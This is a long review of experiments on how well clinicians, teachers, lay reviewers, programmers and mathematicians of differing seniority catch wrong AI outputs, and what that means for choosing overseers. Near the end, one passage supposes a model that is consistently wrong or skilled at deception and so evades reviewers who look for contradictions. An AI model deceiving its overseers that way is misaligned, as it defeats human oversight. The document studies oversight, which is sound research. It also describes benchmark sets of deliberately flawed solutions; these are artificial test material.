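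Roser and colleagues also report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right. They suggest that experts are averse to algorithms. This finding is based on only 11 decisions, five of them by experts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The difference in rejecting good advice could also be due to chance, especially with only four experts. Still, these experts were more confident than the non-experts both with and without AI help, and confident people have less reason to follow advice. The most experienced doctors in the eardrum study were also the most confident group, but they were right only 69% of the time when working alone, so they had a lot to gain from advice.

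### Students and trainees

Some experiments compare students with qualified clinicians, who differ in credentials as well as years of experience. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each judged X-rays from three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand. They first saw the X-rays alone, then a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's classification with its confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but classified only 12 of these 21 examinations correctly, and it gave one of its wrong classifications a confidence of 99.3%.

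When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. This is weak evidence that qualification helps, because the figures are averages over examinations and rest on few decisions. If every decision counts equally, the falls are 6.4 and 4.1 points, a difference of about one decision among the 39 that qualified radiographers made after seeing a wrong verdict. People also judged single images before seeing the AI's verdict and whole examinations afterwards, so their accuracy before and after isn't fully comparable.

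There is stronger evidence that students changed their minds more. After seeing the AI's classification, students reported switching 33% of the time and qualified radiographers 19%, which is a statistically significant difference. When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and radiographers' by 14.7. Radiographers gained slightly more while switching less, so they may have been better at choosing when to switch. The overall differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

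*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Twenty-one clinicians (eleven who had finished their medical training and ten who had not) each read four real case files and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the files, an AI system suggested a diagnosis and underlined sentences that matched the official criteria.

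| | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | 9 of 16 correct (56%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 0 of 4 correct (0%) |

Leroy and colleagues see overreliance among trainees and a healthy scepticism among trained clinicians that may sometimes go too far. The trainees' score of 0% comes from only four decisions. Even if training made no difference, the four correct answers in the right-hand column would all come from trained clinicians about one time in 14. The researchers also accidentally left a sentence in one child's file saying that the child had autism. Six of the ten decisions with a wrong AI suggestion concerned this child. Clinicians still got four of these six wrong, so they either overlooked the sentence or believed the AI instead. With so few decisions, the difference between 56% and 67% is also far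 too small to show that trained clinicians rejected good advice.

### A large study in which experience predicted nothing

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested far more radiologists than the mammography and aneurysm experiments did, and reached a different conclusion. Their 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without the predictions of a real AI model. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. The radiologist's error was the distance from the answer key, which was the average estimate of five chest radiologists with at least ten years of experience. The effect of AI help was

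effect = error without AI − error with AI

so a positive number means that the AI helped. Individual effects ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. For comparison, radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, based on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology or had used AI tools before. The three facts didn't predict the effect reliably, alone or together. When they used all three to divide the radiologists into those who should benefit less and those who should benefit more, the average effects were practically the same, at 0.09 and 0.07 points respectively.

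Skill still matters with AI help. Radiologists who made smaller errors alone also made smaller errors with AI. People choosing overseers can therefore learn something from testing candidates without AI, even if the test doesn't show whom the AI will help most.

The study also corrects a common statistical mistake, which is to overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad score to be followed by a more ordinary one. This tendency can make AI seem to help weak performers most when it doesn't. Suppose a radiologist whose usual error is 10 points has bad luck on one set of cases and has an error of 13. With AI, on the same cases, the luck evens out and the error is 10 again, so the AI seems to have removed 3 points of error even though it had no effect. Similarly, AI would seem to have harmed a radiologist who had good luck without it.

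If researchers plot each person's benefit against their error without AI, using the same cases for both, the slope of the line is

slope = (covariance of true error and true benefit + variance of luck) ÷ (variance of true error + variance of luck)

If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero and the slope should be zero, but if luck makes up 30% of the variation in measured error, the slope comes out at 0.3. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed their data this way, they got a highly significant slope of 0.31. They then measured each radiologist's error without AI on one set of patients and the benefit on a separate set, so that luck on the first set could not affect the second. The relationship was no longer significant. Sorting people by years of experience avoids this problem, because experience doesn't depend on luck with the cases.

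### How both results can hold

Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of AI help over all cases, most of which the AI handled fairly well, whereas the experiments with wrong suggestions cover only the AI's failures. Inexperienced people could gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong, and these differences could cancel out in the net effect. The residents looking for aneurysms fit this pattern, since they found more real aneurysms but also believed more false marks. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the same combination of gain and risk in junior doctors.

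Wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate in the large study. The AI's help reduced their errors by 0.7 points on average when its estimate was within 20 points of the answer key, but their errors grew by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. Yu and colleagues don't report whether experience reduced this harm.

Experience could substantially protect radiologists from wrong AI predictions and still not reliably predict the net effect of AI on their performance. In roughly 18% of judgements, the AI was more than 20 points off. To produce an overall effect of about 0.08, those predictions must have made radiologists worse by about 2.6 points on average. Suppose experienced radiologists lost only half as much, 1.3 points. Because the AI was this far off in only 18% of judgements, their net effect would be better by only about 0.24 points. The averages for the two groups of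 radiologists are each uncertain by about 0.32 points either way, so by this rough calculation the study could easily have missed such a difference.

The groups also differed. Yu and colleagues split radiologists at six years of experience, while the inexperienced groups in the other studies included students and first-year residents. If most of the protection develops early in a career, a split at six years would hardly show it. The mammography experiment counts against this explanation, because its moderately experienced radiologists were misled almost as easily as its inexperienced ones.

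Other studies of net effects suggest that less experienced readers gain somewhat more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, 13 of which allowed a comparison by experience. AI help raised sensitivity from 0.62 to 0.77 among readers with under five years of experience, and from 0.77 to 0.85 among those with ten or more. The proportional reduction in missed cancers was similar, at 39% for the less experienced group and 35% for the most experienced. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because many studies had only one reader at a given level of experience.

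### How realistic the experiments are

Together, these experiments make it likely that experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI labels, and very unlikely that it gives them full protection. The size of the effect is much less certain. The aneurysm study had three readers at each experience level, so even if experience made no difference, all three very experienced readers would outperform all three inexperienced ones one time in 20. The study reports much smaller probabilities because it treats the 30 ratings in each group as independent, although only three people made them.

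The AI was also wrong unusually often. It misclassified 30% of the main set of mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and 43% of the radiographers' examinations. Cancer was common too in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, where 40 of the 60 mammograms showed it. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial in which radiologists using AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women. These experiments don't show whether experienced people would do better or worse if errors were rarer. They might be less suspicious after hundreds of correct suggestions, or they might notice more easily when one looks odd.

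Invented suggestions let the experimenter choose which cases the AI gets wrong. Real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, which makes it hard to tell whether people did badly because of the AI or because of the case. Yu and colleagues warn of this problem in their own data. But invented errors may be unlike those a real system would make. Sánchez therefore treats the mammography experiment as evidence that radiologists can be misled, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening. The participants also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

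Real consequences can make clinicians follow an AI they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel legally compelled to order a follow-up for a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents sometimes put a mammogram in the right category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the AI. An experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count these cases as correct. Senior doctors may have more freedom to overrule the AI, but none of these studies tested that.

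A label or a mark is also simpler to check than the written advice that language models give physicians, so the results may not apply to other AI outputs. For imaging, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the particular AI system, in a realistic simulation, before deciding whether they should use it. Such a test would need many wrong suggestions. With 12, as in the mammography experiment, luck would typically move a person's score by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. With 100, it would typically move the score by up to 5.

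## Experiments with wrong AI grades, data and written advice

A clinician can check an AI's label on an X-ray by looking at the X-ray. It can take more work to check a student's exam grade, a figure from a company report or a written argument for a diagnosis. A written argument also gives the reader reasons to accept it. Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, confident text could increase automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

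### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

Most experiments with wrong AI suggestions can't show whether people would have followed the same mistake from a human. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers in the teacher's own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 already entered. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the grade and told others that an AI had.

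The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, a checklist marked four of the five parts of the student's work as correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct and the work deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

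| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, which is the adjusted difference divided by the gap for a colleague's grade (0.30 ÷ 1.38). The simple averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. By either measure, the label changed the final grade by only two or three tenths of a point.

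For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades in a combined analysis. Treating the two published estimates as independent gives a weaker result, a difference of 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28. The idea that teachers defer to an AI only when it is harsh therefore needs replication.

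Teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error, even though the checklist made the fair grade almost obvious. If nobody went past the fair grade, they corrected 54% of the error when the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an AI's. The amount left uncorrected in a colleague's grade is more surprising than the effect of the label. Some teachers may have had a reason to keep the grade low, such as thinking that the part the student got wrong was the most important one.

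The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the gap the suggestion caused. All the suggestions were wrong, and the teachers who made the biggest corrections might have changed correct ones too.

### Age, degrees and teaching experience

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44) and teachers who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and not statistically significant. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

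If these differences are real, the measure of seniority a school uses to choose overseers would affect how much they defer to AI grades. The oldest teachers would defer less, those with the highest degrees would defer more, and years of teaching would make little difference.

Age mattered and experience did not, which is odd because the two usually rise together. Age may be a proxy for something else, such as how people first learned to use computers. Younger teachers may also be more likely to hold a postgraduate degree, in which case the findings about age and degrees would overlap.

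Monash Business School's own account of the study, *AI blind spot*, goes further than the paper by describing younger, better-qualified and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the groups differ. If half of the teachers were under 51, the overall effect of 0.30 would imply an effect of about 0.14 in the older half, which is smaller but in the same direction. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. They also looked at nine characteristics in two versions of the experiment, and chance alone would make about one of those 18 comparisons look significant.

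Preregistration can help with this problem because it shows which comparisons researchers planned before they saw the data. The paper describes the experiment as preregistered, and Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered it in December 2024 under the title *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. The public part of the record describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one with a human first grader and one with an AI. It names no subgroups and does not mention harsh and lenient versions. Part of the record is private, so the full plan may have included them, but on the public evidence the subgroup results are hypotheses still to be tested.

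The same team may test one of them in a registered trial, described in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). Its planned comparisons include teaching experience, subject and previous use of AI. The trial also examines whether teachers can tell good AI advice from bad, which the first experiment could not test.

### Figures taken from company reports

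The teachers were judging work in their own subject. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested people without relevant training on checking AI-extracted data, a task that companies often give to such people. The 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, which participants could accept or flag as wrong. The researchers had written these figures themselves, copying kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

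The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last. Whether they were correct made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven, four of which were wrong.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with favourable attitudes missed more errors. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics such as age and sex. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also flagged more of the correct figures as errors.

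Scepticism may therefore make people flag figures more readily without making them better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Flagging readily was a good strategy in this test because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 5 more of every 100 wrong figures than an enthusiast, but wrongly flags 3 more of every 100 correct ones (invented numbers). If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is 1.6 points higher. If only 5% are wrong, it is 2.6 points lower. People running a programme who worry mainly about missed errors might still prefer the sceptic, but they could also just ask everyone to flag more readily.

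Participants aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than those aged 18 to 34, a difference in the same direction as the one among Greek teachers. The older participants had no obvious extra experience with emissions data, so this result is weak evidence about seniority. It does suggest that older people may accept fewer AI errors for reasons unrelated to their profession, so comparisons of junior and senior evaluators should account for age.

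Participants also flagged fewer figures when flagging took slightly more work. Half of them had to type in the right value for each figure they flagged, and this group missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms than the rest. Their accuracy was slightly higher before adjustment for other factors (68% against 66%) and no different after it. Requiring reviewers to justify every rejection is therefore likely to reduce rejections, perhaps especially from senior people with little time. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy.

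### Written explanations of a diagnosis

People may accept a wrong AI answer because it comes with a fluent explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone judged 12 photographs of skin, with and without an AI's answer. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model.

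The AI was wrong on two of the lay people's 12 photographs. Written explanations had the largest effects on this group, in both directions.

| Lay people's change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

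The AI gave ten right answers and two wrong ones, and written explanations still raised lay people's average accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any other format. So a format can improve people's answers overall while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. A company that measured only average accuracy would choose written explanations, even though lay people oversaw the AI worse with them than with any other format.

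The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. But the physicians and lay people did different tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. Lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, and were right 69.7% of the time without help. Physicians had to name the disease from a photograph alone, with no medical history, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time.

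The physicians therefore had little accuracy to lose. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong as on the rest, their accuracy on those photographs could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people lost 21.1 points with a written explanation.

The physicians also made limited use of the AI when it was right. Its help raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, to about 33%, but copying its answer every time would have raised it to about 79%. They listed the right disease among their top three choices about 60% of the time, so they often considered the AI's answer without putting it first. They may have resisted wrong answers partly because they were reluctant to adopt any answer that wasn't their own.

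Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same photographs as the physicians. They called a participant "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13). Greater expertise in skin disease was also linked to less deference, by a similar amount, after adjusting for whether the person was a student or a physician, which separates domain knowledge from rank.

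The definition of deference is flawed because it can include people who ignore the AI but can't diagnose the cases themselves. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would still get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and so would usually count as deferential. Part of the difference between students and physicians could therefore come from knowledge rather than trust in the AI.

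Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the most deferential people were the least accurate when they worked alone. This finding has the same flaw, because the definition makes some such link inevitable. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* goes further and states that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". That claim rests on a comparison of students with physicians, which doesn't show that a physician with 25 years in practice resists wrong advice better than one with five.

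### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

Physicians may do worse when they have more to lose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

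Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

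These averages understate the effect of a single flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the three flawed ones caused all of the loss, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

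Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so, as with the mammograms, part of that loss comes from not having good advice. Physicians were still not immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

The trial had 22 physicians in each group, too few for a useful comparison of junior and senior doctors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* did compare intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians, 42 in all, who diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting a language model's help. The effect of the help did not differ significantly by seniority (P = 0.10). The paper rightly warns against reading this as proof that both ranks benefit equally, since the sample was small and included no juniors. It also doesn't separate out the cases in which the model was wrong.

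The Pakistani trial's title attributes the loss to automation bias, but wrong information can mislead people whatever its source. A physician who relied on a textbook misprint or a colleague's confident mistake might do just as badly. To show that people trust a machine too much, an experiment also has to present the same mistake as coming from a human and compare the results.

The Greek experiment did this, and its results mostly support the objection. Teachers left much of the error uncorrected under both labels. The AI label made this somewhat worse, but only for harsh grades.

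The objection matters a good deal for choosing overseers, even though a patient gets the wrong treatment either way. If people fail because they trust machines too much, a programme should look at candidates' attitudes to AI or train them to be more sceptical. If they fail because they can't recognise wrong information from any source, it should look for people who know the subject.

### Knowledge, trust and order

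The emissions experiment gives the clearest sign of how much knowledge matters. Participants caught 82% of errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the suggested figure was correct, but participants had to know about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% judged it correctly. People without the knowledge both missed errors and rejected a correct answer, so making them more sceptical would not have solved the problem.

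Specialists in emissions accounting would presumably find these tables easier, whatever they think of AI. Beck and colleagues did not test specialists, but their result fits the imaging experiments, such as the one in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings better than less experienced ones.

The checklist in the grading experiment showed every teacher which parts were wrong, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the result. The experiment mainly tested whether teachers were willing to overrule the grade, and years of teaching made no significant difference to how the AI label affected that willingness. This is consistent with the idea that experience helps people mainly by helping them recognize errors, though one question per teacher is a rough test.

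Trust is harder to assess because what people say about AI may not match what they do. On scales from −5 to +5, the Greek teachers averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for how ethically acceptable they found it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. In the emissions experiment, however, people with less favourable attitudes to AI missed fewer errors.

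Goulas and colleagues try to explain the result for harsh grades with teachers' ratings of whoever had given the grade. They calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (The shares total more than 100% because each rating is analysed separately.) This explanation is plausible but not well supported, partly because their account of the ratings is inconsistent. They report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, but they also explain the effect by saying that the AI label went with higher perceived ability. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing their own grade, so someone who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader as able in order to justify keeping it.

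Whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own could matter even if they are knowledgeable. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's answer, and showed others the answer from the start. They report that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its answer first. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Physicians who read the explanation first may look for signs in the photograph that fit it, instead of comparing it with a diagnosis they have already made. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

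The evidence for this effect is weaker than the recommendation suggests. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only three or four people. Among lay people, deference increased by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. After the second round of answers, when both groups had seen the same information, physicians' overall accuracy was about the same in either order (a difference of 2 points, with a 95% interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better when the AI came first).

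People can also be misled when they make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The Swedish doctors and students in the eardrum experiment diagnosed first, and wrong AI suggestions still swayed them about half the time. Someone who is unsure of an answer has little reason to stick with it when a confident-sounding AI suggestion contradicts it, even after writing it down.

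## Experiments on finding flaws in model reasoning

Proofs, computer programs and legal arguments take a long time to check because each step can look reasonable even when the conclusion is wrong. Some junior evaluators have found flaws in this kind of reasoning as well as senior ones, but the direct comparisons are too small to show which group is better. There is better evidence that knowing the exact subject helps, whatever the evaluator's rank.

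### Doctors and programmers of different seniority

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues asked ten doctors to judge GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions. The doctors read the model's reasoning, picked their own answer from five options and explained what the model had got wrong. They could search online, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly failed, so 80% of its answers were wrong by the exam's answer key. One doctor answered every question, and the other nine split the same questions among themselves in a second round.

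| Doctor | Questions answered | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Medical resident | 319 | 52.0% |
| Surgical resident | 35 | 57.1% |
| Doctor awaiting UK registration | 35 | 57.1% |
| Seven licensed UK doctors | 34 to 70 each | 50.7% to 58.8% |

Two of the juniors tied for the second-highest score among the nine, so a junior can keep up with seniors, though rank may still make a difference. With about 35 questions each, chance typically shifts a person's score by 8 points either way, and the highest and lowest scores among nine equally able doctors would usually be at least 20 points apart. Here they were only 8 points apart, so the ranking is very weak evidence of who judged better. The answer key also came from an American exam, and standards of care in Britain sometimes differ. The surgical resident had passed the American licensing exams, which may have helped.

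For the resident who answered every question, expectations about the model mattered more than seniority. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told the doctors that the model did badly on this set. The resident's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other doctors' scores hardly changed, so the later questions were probably no easier. Practice may explain part of the resident's improvement, but a one-sentence warning is easy to try.

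Experience didn't clearly help programmers either. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional software engineers use an AI coding assistant on tasks with security risks that the instructions didn't mention. Only two engineers caught one of these risks. One, with two years of experience, noticed that the AI's code would let any user edit another user's profile. The other, with three years, asked the assistant whether anything else was unsafe, and it raised a risk he hadn't thought of.

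None of the four engineers who had started their careers with AI tools caught anything. But if two of the 14 engineers succeeded at random, there would be about a 50% chance that neither was among those four. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, so it provides no evidence about veterans. In interviews, the more experienced engineers named security risks more precisely, but none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the assistant.

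This gap between what people know and what they do is a reason to be cautious about surveys. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports that about 45% of professional developers said they always check AI-written code before using it, a higher rate than among novices or non-developers. The figure may be accurate, but it is self-reported, and developers who always check can still miss bugs.

A much larger study, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), asked 447 Microsoft engineers, from entry level to principal, to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. These participants were suitable for comparing how well each rank finds bugs, but the published analysis instead covers how highly they rated the code and how many comments they left.

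The study shows that the author's rank can distort a review. Engineers rated identical code higher when it was labelled as a principal engineer's work than when it was labelled as an entry-level engineer's. The difference was small, about 0.15 on a standardised scale, and didn't vary significantly with the reviewer's own rank. Labelling the code as AI-assisted made no detectable difference. If the same bias applies to AI outputs, evaluators may be more lenient towards an answer that a senior colleague has already endorsed, so it would be sensible to hide the colleague's name.

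Some study designs can't measure whether reviewers flag flaws. The participants in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) were mostly master's students, with 14 professionals for comparison. They had to choose the better of two AI-written repairs and couldn't answer that both were inadequate.

### Knowing the exact subject

Highly qualified people can misjudge an AI's argument in research mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs by AI models, had additional mathematicians regrade the answers to 18 questions. Some of them marked a solution as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem the model had cited exists and applies. The original graders knew their own questions better and were less likely to make this mistake. A professor from a neighbouring field might therefore wrongly reject a proof that a doctoral student in the right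 field would accept.

The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. So a second opinion is most useful when a programme needs to know where an argument fails.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, followed the same principle, putting subject expertise ahead of seniority when choosing its 48 graders. Some had a doctorate, while others were doctoral candidates or had only taken doctoral courses. The organisers gave each grader problems from fields in which they had published, assigned two graders to each problem where possible, and asked a third to settle disagreements.

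In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, a surgical resident was the main reviewer of AI-written arguments about surgery, and a general practitioner was the second. They checked 2,383 sentences for anything illogical, untrue or misleading. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 598 (56%). Recchia and colleagues left the other 479 out of their scoring, so a surgical mistake that only the resident caught doesn't count.

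### Models against human experts

*FindTheFlaws* contains five sets of problems with long solutions, some correct and some flawed. Its purpose is to let researchers test whether a judge has found the real error. The medical questions form one set, and the others are:

- **Science:** 191 very difficult questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. Twenty experts, 17 of them with doctorates, revised most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert.
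- **Mathematics:** 95 problems with errors inserted by a model and reviewed by hand.
- **Code:** 648 programming problems, about half with a bug. The researchers ran test cases to confirm that the faulty programs failed.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** 452 model-written arguments that experts annotated sentence by sentence. Lojban is an invented language whose grammar a computer can check.

The code and grammar questions have the most reliable answer keys because a machine can confirm them. The other answer keys depend on experts' opinions, though several people usually had to agree.

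Recchia and colleagues (2026) scored eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 on two measures. The first is for judging whether an item is sound or flawed, and the second is the share of flawed items where the judge also described the right error. The table shows the parts that have a human comparison on both measures.

| | Verdict: best model | Verdict: human experts | Right error: best model | Right error: human experts |
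|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The verdict score is known as F1 and runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2A ÷ (2A + B + C)

Here A is the number of sound items accepted, B the number of flawed items accepted and C the number of sound items rejected. The score depends heavily on how many items are sound. Somebody who accepted everything would get 0.44 on the medical answers but 0.87 on the surgery sentences that the human experts judged. The experts scored 0.55 for medicine and 0.94 for surgery, which is only 0.11 and 0.07 higher.

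The best models clearly beat the human on the medical questions, but the human was a single clinician. The models had no advantage on the surgery questions, where the human score came from a majority vote of three clinicians. Picking the best of eight models after seeing the results also makes the models look slightly better than they are. The medical exam questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. The results show that a model can be a better checker than an individual expert, but not that it can beat a well-chosen panel.

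In principle, a person who checks with such a model's help could do at least as well as the model, but they would need to know when to believe it.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

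In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the chat, but copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

Whether a person improves on copying depends on how often they correct the model and how often they wrongly overrule it:

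gain over copying = e × c − (1 − e) × w

In this formula, e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. The participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors, so c was 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that w was about 18%. The gain is then 0.25 × 0.38 − 0.75 × 0.18, or about −0.04, which is the 4 points they lost.

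Overruling the model improves accuracy only if c is more than (1 − e) ÷ e times as large as w. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, c must be more than three times as large as w, but for these participants it was about twice as large. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, c must be more than 19 times as large. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for anyone to improve accuracy by overruling it. Domain knowledge helps because it can raise c while lowering w, whereas general suspicion raises both.

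Even the 38% figure overstates how well people found flaws in the model's reasoning. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer, and in four, participants seem to have got it right by entering the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

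Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy. It did help when the model was wrong, though this result comes from an unplanned analysis. It might still be useful to a programme concerned mainly with rare, serious errors.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 106 freelancers who had done well on a small trial version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of research questions the model had written to help them check it. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, again no better than copying the model's answers. After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they had confirmed some of its true statements and missed the false one.

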